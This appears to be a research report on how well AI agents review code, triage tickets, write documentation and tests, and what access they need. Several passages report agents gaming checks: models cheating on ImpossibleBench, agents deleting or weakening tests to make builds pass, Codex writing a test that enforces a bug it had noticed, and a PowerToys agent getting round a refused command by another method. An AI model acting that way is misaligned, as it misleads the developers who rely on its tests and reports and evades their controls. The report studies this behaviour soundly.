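CRBugBench measures the bugs that agents find but not their false alarms, which is an important gap. The Opus 5 agent made about six comments per review, and the Opus 4.6 agent about two. Each task contained one known bug, so most of the newer agent's comments concerned something else, and nobody checked how many of those were right. The longer lists of comments also explain part of the improvement between the two models. If only the first comment in each review counts, the Opus 4.6 agent found about 36% of the bugs and the Opus 5 agent about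 42%.

Simpler tests provide some evidence on false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports on six AI reviewers that judged whether whole programs were correct. They rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. They approved about 1% of the faulty ones. Review agents normally explain their verdicts, so the higher figure is probably more relevant, though judging a complete program differs from reviewing a change to a large repository.

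The same work shows that false alarms are easy to overcount. An earlier scoring method put false rejections at 41.9% and 60.7% for the two kinds of request. The much lower figures came from programs whose labels the researchers had audited, and even then many of the supposedly false rejections were of programs with real defects. Some comments that developers dismiss as false alarms may also be correct.

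### The price of a false alarm

Suppose a company's review agent posts 200 comments a day and developers find 36% of them useful, roughly the acceptance rate among the CodeRabbit comments that drew replies. If each of the other 128 takes three minutes to dismiss, developers lose 6.4 hours, most of one person's working day. Each of the 72 useful comments would have to save more than five minutes to make up for this.

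The agent itself is cheap by comparison. At about six comments per review, 200 comments would come from about 32 pull requests, and reviewing those at $2.97 each would cost about $95. 1mg paid even less for its review agent, about $1.25 in model fees per pull request, based on five months of spending.

Whether the lost hours are worthwhile depends mainly on how many serious bugs the pull requests contain. If four of the 32 have a bug that human reviewers would miss, an agent that finds 64% of such bugs would catch two or three a day, and the team would spend about two and a half hours on dismissed comments for each one caught. That is well worth the time if the bug would have charged customers twice for their lamps. But if only one of the 32 pull requests has such a bug, the time rises to about ten hours per bug caught, and a team working on a prototype might reasonably switch the agent off.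 A benchmark in which every change contains a bug doesn't show how common such bugs are in a team's own pull requests.

In this example, the daily loss falls to about two hours if a developer needs only one minute to dismiss a comment. Many developers probably ignore unwelcome comments within a few seconds, which reduces the loss further but makes them more likely to ignore correct warnings too.

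A filter could remove bad comments before anyone sees them, but it would remove good ones too. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject. It flagged 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. If developers rejected the test comments at the same rate as in the whole study, the filter would also have hidden about half of the comments that they accepted or discussed. In the example, the filter would cut the time lost from 6.4 hours to less than one, but it might also hide the comment about the double charge.

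Limiting the number of comments seems to have a smaller downside, because current agents are fairly good at putting the most important ones first. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, posting only the Opus 5 agent's three highest-ranked comments would have roughly halved the number that developers had to read. It would also have lowered the share of known bugs found to about 63%, from about 77% with up to ten comments per review.

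## How well do agents sort tickets and write documentation?

To triage a complaint, an agent has to work out how the software is supposed to behave. It often consults the documentation for this, so an error there can lead it to misjudge the ticket. Agents in 2026 are good at recognising invalid tickets when they can run the code and follow a suitable checklist, but they are less reliable at setting priorities. When they write documentation, they seldom invent features, but they often misdescribe real ones or leave out a step that the reader needs.

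### From a new ticket to a closed one

The developers of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, had 2,244 open issues in August 2026 and built an agent to help them decide which to close. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes how the agent investigated each issue on an isolated machine. It read the conversation and searched for related issues, code changes and documentation. If necessary, it tried to reproduce the bug on the reported version and on newer ones. It then looked for evidence against its conclusion and returned a reason, a confidence score and links to its sources. The agent could not close issues itself, so maintainers made each decision, usually after reading the summary and checking the sources.

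In about three weeks, the project closed 1,462 issues, including some outside this review, most often because they were already fixed (543), duplicates (278) or reports of intended behaviour (237). People reopened only three, which Hernanz takes as a sign that most decisions were right. But an issue was reopened only if someone noticed the closure and objected within 14 days, and many people who had reported a bug years earlier had probably stopped paying attention. The project's previous method closed issues after a long period without activity. It closed some that should have stayed open, because neglected bugs can go inactive just as fixed ones do.

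### How accurate is each step?

*IssueLighter* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can tell valid reports from invalid ones in three Python projects. About half of the 520 reports collected were invalid, most often because the user had misunderstood the intended behaviour. With GPT-5, the agent judged 96.2% of the test reports correctly. The same model judged about 78% correctly when it had the same criteria but read only the reports' text.

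The ability to run code explains little of this gain by itself. An agent that could run commands but had only a general definition of validity scored 76.5%. Adding a list of 13 common reasons for rejection raised the score to 82.5%, and the rest of the gain came from separate instructions for each type of ticket. For a bug report, the agent had to reproduce the problem, check whether the latest version still had it, and compare the behaviour with the documentation. Each judgement took about two minutes and cost 4.5 cents. The score may be lower in other projects, because the researchers drew the list of reasons from the same collection of reports they used for the test.

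The search for duplicates usually has two stages because a model cannot read thousands of old tickets for every new one. Elastic's *Duplicate Issue Detector*, a ready-made workflow, first lists the titles of the newest 500 and the oldest 500 issues. The agent scans this list for obvious matches, runs more specific searches, and posts a notice if it finds a strong match. In a project with 3,000 issues, the list omits 2,000, and the agent can find a match among those only if it chooses the right search terms. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) notes the same limit for crash reports, where a model cannot recognise a duplicate that the first search missed.

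There is little evidence on how often models correctly identify duplicate bug reports. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) tested ten models on 75 bug reports from a firmware project. The reports contained two confirmed pairs of duplicates, and nearly every model found one of the pairs. Several models also flagged reports that were not duplicates. The researchers found the two pairs by checking what the models flagged, so the results would not include any pair that all the models missed.

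To close a ticket as already fixed, an agent has to find the change that fixed the problem. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) found that the best models gave the right answer for 92–93% of issues. Issues were difficult when developers had merged related changes but none of them fixed the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 88% of these cases, while the small model Qwen3-4B recognised only 53%. A team that used a cheap model for this step could close many tickets about bugs that still exist.

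Labels are harder to score, because several may fit the same ticket. In *LabelMate* (2026), a second language model judges whether each label accurately describes the report. This method counts wrong labels but not missing ones, so a security report labeled only "bug" would get a perfect score. Choosing the component that a ticket concerns is a narrower task. According to *TriagerX* (2025), a model trained on one project's past tickets named the right component on its first guess 78% of the time and within its first three guesses 97% of the time.

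Models seem to be weakest at assigning priority. In the firmware project, the best model chose the same level as the developers (low, medium or high) for 67% of reports, while always answering "medium" would have matched 43%. The developers' choices are partly subjective, so no model could be expected to match them all. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) found that models also misjudge the severity of security reports that outsiders submit for a reward. Its results suggest that making the formal part of the scoring explicit would help.

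How well an agent routes tickets depends on how many people it can choose from. Siavash and colleagues' best model picked the right developer for 97% of 37 reports, with the help of rules about who handles which part of the code. In one of the *TriagerX* tests, with 1,641 possible developers, the first guess was right only 33% of the time. Siavash and colleagues also report that automation cut triage from an average of 10.9 days per ticket to seven minutes for all 37. But most of the 10.9 days was presumably waiting time, and a ticket assigned within minutes may still wait for a busy developer.

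The best evidence on the last step, the reply, comes from a support queue at Amazon. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes an agent that drafted answers from the documentation while engineers continued to handle the tickets. Three language models compared the 1,121 claims in 192 drafts with the engineers' replies, which addressed only 302 of the claims. Of these, 81.1% were correct and 57 were wrong, or about three wrong claims for every ten drafts. A fourth model, from the same family as the agent, counted 164 wrong claims, so the error rate depends heavily on which model does the judging.

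Many of the mistakes concerned facts missing from the documentation. When a user asked why a long analysis had disappeared, the agent suggested it might be hidden in the default view. The engineer knew that maintenance had restarted the machine and the restarted job had then hit an undocumented time limit. The agent's answer was plausible and consistent with its sources, so a user would have had little reason to doubt it.

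### When one mistake costs more than a hundred others

A single accuracy figure gives all of these mistakes equal weight. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari, 2026) tested how well two models could pick out the security reports in five projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 74% of them on average but also flagged 18% of the ordinary reports. GPT-4.1 found only 23% and flagged 5% of the ordinary ones. Both models date from 2025, so the results are better evidence of the trade-off between missed security reports and false alarms than of how well current agents perform.

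Suppose the lamp shop receives 1,000 tickets, of which 20 report security flaws. At Gemini's rates, an agent would find about 15 of the 20 and raise 176 false alarms. At GPT-4.1's rates, it would find about five and raise 49. GPT-4.1's rates give the higher share of correct decisions, 94% compared with 82%, but this measure is misleading because an agent that never flagged anything would score 98%.

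If a person needs one minute to remove a wrong label, the first agent's extra false alarms take about two hours to clear, but ten more security reports reach someone who can deal with them. Even at ten minutes per alarm, the 21 hours could be worthwhile, because a missed report may go unread for weeks. The risk is greatest if the agent can also close tickets. For example, it might mistake a report about stolen card numbers for a duplicate of an ordinary complaint about the checkout page and close it. The flaw may then stay open until a customer loses money, yet this mistake lowers the accuracy figure no more than a wrong label does.

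Elastic's detector avoids this outcome by only posting a notice about a possible duplicate. The Next.js team goes further by letting agents close up to 25 issues a week without requiring anyone to read the reports first. An agent can close an issue only if the first agent gives a score of at least 80 and a second agent looks for convincing reasons to keep the issue open and finds none. The deployment is still limited because people review every code change.

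### What happens when these agents run

Accuracy tests usually assume that the agent can read the ticket and finish the job. In *GH-AWTrace*, Khelifi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected execution logs, which record what happened during each run, from GitHub Agentic Workflows. The dataset covers 25,014 workflows in 5,051 repositories, but only 6,040 of the workflows had logs with content, partly because GitHub deletes old logs. It contains 562,877 logs with content, all from the 90 days to 21 September 2026.

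Agents in these workflows run on a schedule more often than they respond to individual tickets. Schedules started 45% of the logged runs, while comments on issues and pull requests started 10% and changes to issues, such as opening one, started just under 5%. Another 1.07 million log archives were empty. In an early check of 2,900 of these, most showed only skipped jobs, meaning that an event triggered the workflow but its conditions prevented the jobs from running.

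Almost a third of the logs (31.7%) came from failed runs. This is not the agents' error rate, because a run can also fail when the model provider rejects a login, as happened to an agent scanning for test failures in .NET. A successful run also does not prove that the agent did its task well.

In two triage runs, permissions affected the agent's work. In an OpenFeature repository, a filter hid the text of the issue the agent was supposed to sort, so the agent reported the task as incomplete. According to GitHub, this filter can screen content based on how much the project trusts the content's author. It protects the agent from planted instructions, but in a public project many of the tickets that need sorting come from strangers. In Microsoft's PowerToys repository, the system refused the command the agent chose for publishing its summary, but the agent succeeded with another method.

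The cost per ticket is usually small but varies. In GitHub's sample cost report for a triage workflow, six runs cost $2.57 in total. One run reached its limit after 44 turns and accounted for about $1 of that.

### Writing and updating documentation

Agents already write a lot of documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) found that 41.5% of 33,097 pull requests by agents changed documentation. Checking this documentation is difficult because two very different texts can both be correct. Some benchmarks for code comments and internal documentation test whether a model can use the text to answer questions about the program. User guides also have to help a person complete a task.

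*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on user documentation from open-source projects. Each agent received a code change or a report of missing documentation and had to decide whether any page needed an update and, if so, write the update. A language model checked the result against a list of requirements for that task. In a sample, its verdicts matched human ones for 93.9% of the requirements. The checks did not include running every documented command.

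The best agent scored 47.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines the quality of the updates with how often the agent correctly left the documentation alone. When an update was needed, no agent produced one free of critical defects more than 39% of the time. Some agents also made many unnecessary edits, which maintainers then have to review. GPT-5.5 changed the documentation in 25 of the 35 cases that needed no change. Newer models may do better. Two of the paper's authors work for a company that builds documentation agents and could benefit from low scores for general-purpose ones.

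In an audit of 1,267 updates, only 6.1% contained invented content, such as a command option that does not exist, while 36.6% misstated something real. For example, one agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on server clusters, uses a new method by default for both installations and upgrades. Software installed with version 3 actually keeps the old method unless the user switches. The agent explained this later on the page, but a reader who stopped after the opening would have been misled about the default. The most common problem, in 45.5% of the updates, was that the text omitted a decision, a step or a way to recover from an error, so a reader could not finish the task.

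Release notes, which list the changes in a new version, also suffer from omissions. Experts who rated existing notes for *ReleaseEval* (2025) gave completeness 3.85 out of 5, the lowest of four qualities. A test that rewards similarity to such notes would reward their omissions too. *SmartNote* (2025), which presents a tool that generates release notes, instead had people rate notes without knowing which tool had written them. The paper suggests that even simpler tools can write acceptable notes if the project describes its changes well. But agents now write many of those descriptions, and *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that the descriptions may not match the code. A wrong description in a pull request could then end up in the release notes without anyone rereading the code.

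Errors are hardest to notice on pages that nobody has edited. In 13.3% of the DoGBench updates, the agent corrected one page and left another out of date, and agents often stopped searching once they had found a plausible place to edit. *READU* (2026) describes a system that checks a project's README, its introductory page, after every code change. Two checkers look for statements that have become false, one using evidence from the repository and the other using outside sources. Another model call then discards false alarms and duplicates before the system attempts a repair.

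Amazon's system used a register that links code to documentation pages, so that a code change would prompt a check of the right pages. This part found no gaps in 43 days, partly because it could only check code in the register. The whole system found 92 gaps, and one of its main methods was to compare the agent's draft replies with what the engineers told users. After repairs to the documentation, the agent answered 35 of the earlier tickets again, and the judges preferred the new answer in 71.4% of cases. The engineers' corrections were therefore useful beyond the tickets they answered, but comparing replies finds a gap only after a user has run into it.

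### When a bug becomes the documented behaviour

Suppose nobody has fixed the lamp shop's date bug, and a developer asks an agent to document how delivery dates work. The agent reads the code and writes that delivery is on the same day of the following month. This describes the code accurately but presents the bug as a rule. When a customer complains about a delivery date of 31 February, a triage agent may read this documentation and conclude that she has misunderstood the shop's policy.

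The agent that Ran and colleagues built could make this mistake, since it consults documentation to decide whether a user's expectation is reasonable. An agent that looks for bugs might make it too. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, accepts user documentation, including the comments it is generated from, as evidence of how a program should behave. DoGBench would probably not expose the error, because it derives its requirements from the code and the change, and the agent's sentence matches both.

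A plain description can also reveal a bug if the reader knows what the program should do. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026), between 85.9% and 90.5% of the faults visible in a description of the code were easy to judge from the problematic line and a few lines around it. The shop's manager would probably notice "the same day of the following month" sooner than an error in the code. In *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025), summaries of faulty programs helped models repair them most when the prompt included an instruction to expect errors. A developer could therefore ask the agent to list doubtful behaviour separately instead of explaining everything as if it were intentional.

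### Documentation that agents obey

An outdated page used to mislead one reader at a time, who might ask a colleague, but an agent may now repeat the error in replies to many users or build it into new code. Agents do not seem to compensate by checking. Across 557 coding sessions, Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly used documentation to verify the code. Instruction files and the agents' own working notes accounted for 60.5% of the agents' interactions with documentation, and references for programming interfaces made up 1.3%.

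Instruction files tell agents how to work on a project, for instance which command runs the tests. They are often named AGENTS.md, and Codex and GitLab Duo both use that name, according to *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026). Their benefits are uncertain. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that agents followed the instructions well, but that the files did not generally help them complete more tasks and raised costs by over 20%. In another experiment, on 124 pull requests, agents with such a file typically finished faster.

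If agents follow these files closely, they will also follow outdated ones. Treude and Baltes found possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and examines the consequences in 732 runs. In one project, developers had moved a folder of tests, but the test command in the instruction file still used the old location. Agents ran that command in 78 of 80 runs. It found no tests, but the harness reported success because the agents had passed the output through a second program that shortens text, and that program finished normally. As a result, the first check of the repair tested nothing in 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

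The agents usually noticed the problem and found the right folder within a few steps, and they fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs. The problem mostly caused extra work, about two additional tool calls per run for Sonnet. In another project, an outdated line about where to find a piece of code had no effect because none of the tasks required that code. Across all the projects, agents used an outdated location in 133 runs but mentioned the problem in their final message in only 21 of them. No agent corrected the file, which the task had not asked them to do, so the next agent would run into the same problem.

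Outdated rules about how to write code can do more lasting harm, because they may not cause any error. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which an old specification led an agent to calculate combat damage through code that the developers had already replaced. When rules conflicted with the existing code in an experiment by Xu and Wu, Claude Code and Codex followed the rules in 90.1% of the choices. Adding one sentence that told them to prioritize the existing code reversed this tendency. Developers can mislead an agent simply by failing to update the rules, even if no attacker plants false instructions in the files that contain them.

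Some teams also use agents to maintain the instructions. Khelifi and colleagues describe a weekly workflow in one of Microsoft's Azure repositories that turns reviewers' repeated requests into proposed rules. In August 2026 it examined 49 pull requests. One of the rules it proposed was that agents remove credentials from web addresses before logging the addresses. A maintainer refined the proposals and merged them. Adding new rules does not remove old ones, and deleting an outdated line is not always enough. When the file had no test command, Sonnet needed as many tool calls as when the command was wrong, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that maintainers with little time check the test commands first, since almost every repair ends with running the tests.

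## Do tests written by agents find bugs?

Tests written by agents are good at detecting later changes to a program, but they seldom reveal bugs already in it. This is because an agent often takes a test's expected result from the code it is testing.

### A test that protects a bug

Programmers call a test's comparison of the actual result with the expected one an assertion. Suppose the lamp shop promises a 10% discount on orders of ten lamps or more. A developer writes this function, which takes the number of lamps and returns the discount as a percentage:

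```python
def discount(quantity):
    if quantity > 10:
        return 10
    return 0
```

The function has an off-by-one error. The condition should be `quantity >= 10`, meaning ten or more, so a customer who orders exactly ten lamps pays the full price. The developer asks an agent to test the function. The agent reads the code, sees that the discount starts above ten, and tests both sides of that limit:

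```python
def test_discount():
    assert discount(10) == 0
    assert discount(11) == 10
```

The test passes, and it looks careful because it checks a limit, where off-by-one errors occur. But its first assertion passes only if the bug is present. When a developer corrects the condition after a customer complains, the test fails, and she has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. If she trusts the test, she may undo the correction. An agent that had read the shop's promise would have written a test that expected a discount of 10 for ten lamps, and that test would have failed immediately and revealed the bug.

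### Coverage and mutation score

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. It shows which code the tests never reach, but not whether the tests check the results. To measure how well they do, a tool can plant small faults in the code, one at a time, and rerun the tests. The mutation score is the share of these faults that make a test fail, excluding any that don't change the program's behaviour. For example, changing `> 10` to `>= 11` would be excluded because lamps are ordered in whole numbers, so no test could detect the change.

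Suppose a tool plants five faults in the discount function. It changes `>` to `>=`, changes `>` to `<`, raises the limit from 10 to 11, replaces `return 10` with `return 0`, and replaces `return 0` with `return 1`. One test checks only that the discounts for 3 and 20 lamps are not negative. It runs every line, so its coverage is 100%, but it detects none of the faults. A second test checks that the discount is exactly 0 for 3 lamps and 10 for 20 lamps. It has the same coverage and detects three of the five faults, a score of 60%. It misses the two faults that move the limit by one.

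The agent's test detects all five planted faults and gets a perfect score, but the first of these, `>=`, is the correct code. A mutation score measures how well tests detect changes to a program's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. A high score is therefore evidence that the tests will help catch future mistakes, but it doesn't show that the existing code is correct.

### How often tests protect faults

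*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that an earlier model became worse at recognising correct assertions when the code it saw was buggy. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the consequences of this tendency in 145 pull requests from three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas). They planted faults in the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then wrote tests for the faulty code, and the researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version.

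Depending on the project, between 8.4% and 16.9% of the tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one, so they enforced the faulty behaviour. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault. The rest gave the same result on both versions. Ordinary test generators would have discarded the tests that revealed the fault, because they drop any test that still fails after several attempts to make it pass. A stronger model with a written description of the intended behaviour might do better.

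Between 83% and 91% of the protecting tests still protected against their fault at the end of a follow-up that covered later pull requests for up to 14 months. Almost all the others no longer did because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests eventually detected the fault in 36.3% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6.1% of the Qiskit cases and 7.6% of the pandas cases.

Stronger agents make the same mistake, sometimes after recognising the bug. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 runs in which Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote tests for 225 projects. In 11.1% of the runs, the agent kept at least one wrong or weakened expectation. In a geometry library, it noted that the code calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr², then wrote a test that required the wrong area. The agent had been told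 to make all tests pass without changing the code, so a correct test of the area would have broken its instructions. A team can avoid this conflict by letting the agent report a failing test as a possible bug.

Giving the agent the requirements without the code may also help. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models derive expected results from written requirements for ten real bugs. Their results agreed more with the requirements than with the program. The experiment was small, and the researchers wrote the requirements from the known fixes, so each requirement described exactly the behaviour that mattered. A ticket that says only "the bulk discount is broken" would be less useful.

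### The filter at Meta

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, an early industrial system that added tests to those engineers had already written for Instagram and Facebook. Before recommending a test, the tool checked that it built, passed five times in a row and ran code that no existing test reached. In an evaluation on two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. Engineers accepted 73% of the tool's recommendations during test-writing events.

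This filter removes broken and redundant tests, but it also removes any test that reveals an existing bug. Alshahwan and colleagues acknowledge that a failing test may have found a fault. The tool still discards it because it cannot distinguish it from a test whose expected result is wrong, which is more common.

Every step of the filter also involves running code, so an agent that writes tests needs a machine where it can run commands. This is a much broader permission than an agent needs to comment on a pull request, where it only has to read the code.

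Meta's next system, ACH, looked for tests that catch planted faults, whether or not they add coverage. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model first plants a fault similar to a past privacy bug. In a second request, the model checks whether the fault changes the program's behaviour. In a third, it writes a test meant to pass on the original code and fail on the faulty version. The system produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes, or units of code.

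Of these tests, 277 (49%) added no line coverage, so a filter based on coverage would have discarded them. Tests from TestGen-LLM caught only 2.4% of the planted faults, compared with 15% for ACH. Much of this gap arose because TestGen-LLM produced no tests for many classes, and those classes contained 70% of the faults it missed.

Engineers accepted 73% of ACH's tests too, but the rate was 56% at WhatsApp and about 90% at Messenger. Foster and colleagues suspect the teams had different standards. If so, the acceptance rate depends on the reviewers as well as the tests, as it does for review comments.

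Both systems treat the existing code as correct. Meta later built a third that looks for bugs in a change before anyone merges it, described in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The system keeps tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. Suppose the lamp shop's condition had been correct until a developer tidied up the function and typed `>` instead of `>=`. A test based on the old version would check that ten lamps get a discount, and it would fail on the new version.

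When a test passes on the old code but fails on the new, the cause may be a bug or a deliberate change by the developer. The most successful version of the system therefore infers the purpose of a change from its code, title and summary, and lists ways the change could go wrong. Of the tests it wrote, 6.4% passed on the old code and failed on the new, compared with 0.8% to 2.0% of tests written without knowledge of the change.

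Over about six weeks in autumn 2025, Meta's researchers asked 41 engineers whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight of the cases were bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, because the message described the change in behaviour and they did not have to read a test. But people at Meta had first sorted through many other failures to decide which were worth reporting. The method also cannot find a bug that was already in the old version.

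### How agents' tests compare with people's

When their only task is to write tests, current agents do better than people on the usual measures. Pasternak and colleagues removed the existing tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and asked three agents to write new ones. The last column of the table shows the share of tests that still passed after the researchers replaced the code under test with functions that do nothing.

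| Who wrote the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score | Tests that check nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 92.6% | 81.8% | 13.5% |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 91.3% | 77.6% | 12.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 87.3% | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| The projects' developers | 76.2% | 62.5% | 10.7% |

The agents' lead shrinks as projects grow. On the largest projects in the study, with 5,000 to 10,000 lines of code, Codex did about as well as the developers. Many companies have far larger programs. Codex also often stopped once its tests passed. In 55.7% of the 675 runs the researchers examined, it didn't try to measure coverage. When they told it on 41 projects to list all the code first, work out expected results independently and check coverage at the end, its mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%.

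Agents also write effective tests during ordinary development, according to *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026). Leith took tests from a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had built for him over several weeks, undid the code change that accompanied each test, and checked whether the test failed. The tests failed in 96.6% of cases, compared with 97.7% for the web framework Django and 95.4% for pandas, whose tests are mostly human-written. Some of the tests were bound to fail, since a test of a new function always fails if the function is missing. But the agent's tests also detected planted faults about as often as the human-written ones did.

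These results are consistent with the finding that generated tests preserve existing bugs. Leith checked whether tests fail when someone undoes a change, and Pasternak and colleagues used a mutation score to check whether they fail when a new fault is added. Both methods treat the current code as correct, so the agent's test of the lamp discount would do well on either.

Agents do worse when testing is only one part of the job. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents. About half of those that changed the program also changed tests. Where the effect was measurable, the agents' tests increased coverage of the changed lines in only 35.9% of Java pull requests and 22.5% of Python ones. In many of the Java pull requests without a gain, existing tests already ran every changed line. Most of the Python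 pull requests without a gain contained new tests, but these ran other code. Tests also missed 81% of the new Python lines that handle errors, so these lines may first run when something goes wrong for a customer.

More tests do not necessarily help the agent either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) analysed 5,000 runs in which six models tried to resolve real GitHub issues. Writing more or fewer tests did not significantly change the outcome, and GPT-5.2 came close to the top score while rarely writing new test files. The tests may still help people who change the code later, but the experiment did not measure this.

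### Stand-ins and flaky tests

Tests often replace part of a program with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. This is sensible for a payment service, since a test should not charge a real card. But suppose an agent tests the lamp shop's checkout page with a mock discount function that always returns 10. The test then passes whatever the real function does, so it won't reveal the off-by-one error.

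*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to tests added mocks (stand-ins for real components), compared with 26% of other commits. These figures don't measure how many of the mocks were excessive. The paper recommends that teams put guidance on mocks in their agents' instruction files. Badly built mocks also cause false alarms. Becker and colleagues list them among the common reasons why Meta's generated tests failed when there was no bug.

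A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Developers who often see such failures may start to ignore real ones. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) searched test files for patterns that can cause flakiness, such as random values, fixed waiting times and access to files. They found 0.41 such patterns per file in agents' tests and 0.30 in people's. The patterns are only warning signs, because a test that opens a file may work every time. The agents' tests also tried a wider variety of unusual inputs, such as empty lists and missing values.

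Repeated runs catch only the flakiest tests. A test that fails once in twenty runs has a 77% chance of passing five in a row and getting through a filter like Meta's. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) notes that Meta's published figures do not show how many of the generated tests were flaky.

### Changing the test instead of the code

An agent asked to make a failing build pass can repair the code, but it can also delete the failing test or make it less strict. Deleting or loosening the test is often easier, and the build passes either way.

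*ImpossibleBench* (2025) shows that models take such shortcuts. It gives them programming tasks that can't be passed honestly, so every pass involves cheating. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger ones generally did so more often. But impossible tasks put unusual pressure on models, so these results can't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

In merged pull requests, agents seem to delete tests less often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no trace of them, from 391 Java repositories. For changes of similar size in the same repository, the odds that a pull request deleted tests were 23% to 49% lower if an agent was involved, and the odds that it modified existing tests were 24% to 30% lower. When pull requests involving agents did modify tests,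 they added assertions more often.

Dipongkor and colleagues, however, found that agents had deleted 82 tests and added 31 in a small group of Java pull requests where the agents' tests had not improved coverage although there was room to do so. Neither study establishes why the agents deleted tests, and deleting a test is correct when the feature it checks no longer exists. Both looked only at merged changes, so they missed any deletions that reviewers had rejected.

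Weakened tests are harder to count than deleted ones because they are still there and still pass. Pasternak and colleagues found a bad expectation in 11.1% of runs, including some in which the agent had weakened a test. In one, the agent wrote a test that expected a clear error message when the user left out required data. The program crashed with an unrelated error instead, and the agent changed the test to expect the crash. The agent was writing new tests, so the 11.1% figure doesn't measure how often agents weaken existing tests to make a build pass.

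A team can catch many weakened tests by running the original tests against the agent's new code. But it cannot simply forbid agents to edit tests, because some correct fixes require it. An agent that corrects the lamp discount, for example, also has to change the assertion that ten lamps get no discount. In the pull request, this looks much like an agent loosening a test to get its code through. To tell the two apart, the reviewer has to know what the shop promised its customers.

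## What access do these tasks need, and what do agents get?

An agent can review code, sort tickets, write tests or draft documentation without permission to change the main version of a program. Of these tasks, only writing tests always requires a machine where the agent can run code. Many agents get far more access than these tasks need, because teams rarely grant access task by task. Teams install an app, share a key or connect an account, and each of these usually serves several purposes.

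### What each task needs

The table lists the minimum access an agent needs for each job on GitHub. The model key is the credential that lets the harness call a paid model. A vendor that hosts the agent usually supplies its own key.

| Access | Reviewing code | Sorting tickets | Writing tests | Writing documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Yes | Only to investigate a ticket | Yes | Yes |
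| Reading tickets | Optional | Yes | Optional, for expected results | Optional |
| Writing comments or labels | Comments | Labels, perhaps comments | No | No |
| Proposing changes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running code | No | Only to reproduce bugs | Yes | Only to test examples |
| Network access beyond GitHub | Model provider | Model provider, any outside tracker | Model provider, often package downloads | Model provider |
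| Model key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other secrets | No | Only for an outside tracker | Seldom | No |

A team can grant much of this access separately. GitHub has distinct read permissions for code, issues, pull requests and discussions, so a triage agent can read issues without seeing the code. However, the triage agent that Ran and colleagues tested was much more accurate when it could run code and follow detailed instructions than when it read only the text of the reports. A team that wants this accuracy can let the agent run code on a separate machine that holds no keys.

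The review workflow in Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* gives the agent little more access than a review needs. Its token can only read code, issues and pull requests, and the agent posts its findings through a tool that comments on specific lines. The same guide has a general-purpose workflow for answering requests in comments, and that workflow's token can also write to all three. A team that uses the general-purpose workflow only for reviews gives the agent three write permissions it does not need.

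Permission to propose a change is harder to separate from permission to make one. An agent usually opens a pull request by pushing a branch to the repository, which requires write access to the code. That access also lets it change any branch the team has not protected. With staged writes, a separate process creates the branch, so the agent does not need write access.

GitHub's permissions are sometimes too coarse even for comments. Crocodile's *GitHub Permissions* explains that Crocodile, a small review tool, requests write access to code only because GitHub requires that access for resolving a comment thread.

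### How agents get access

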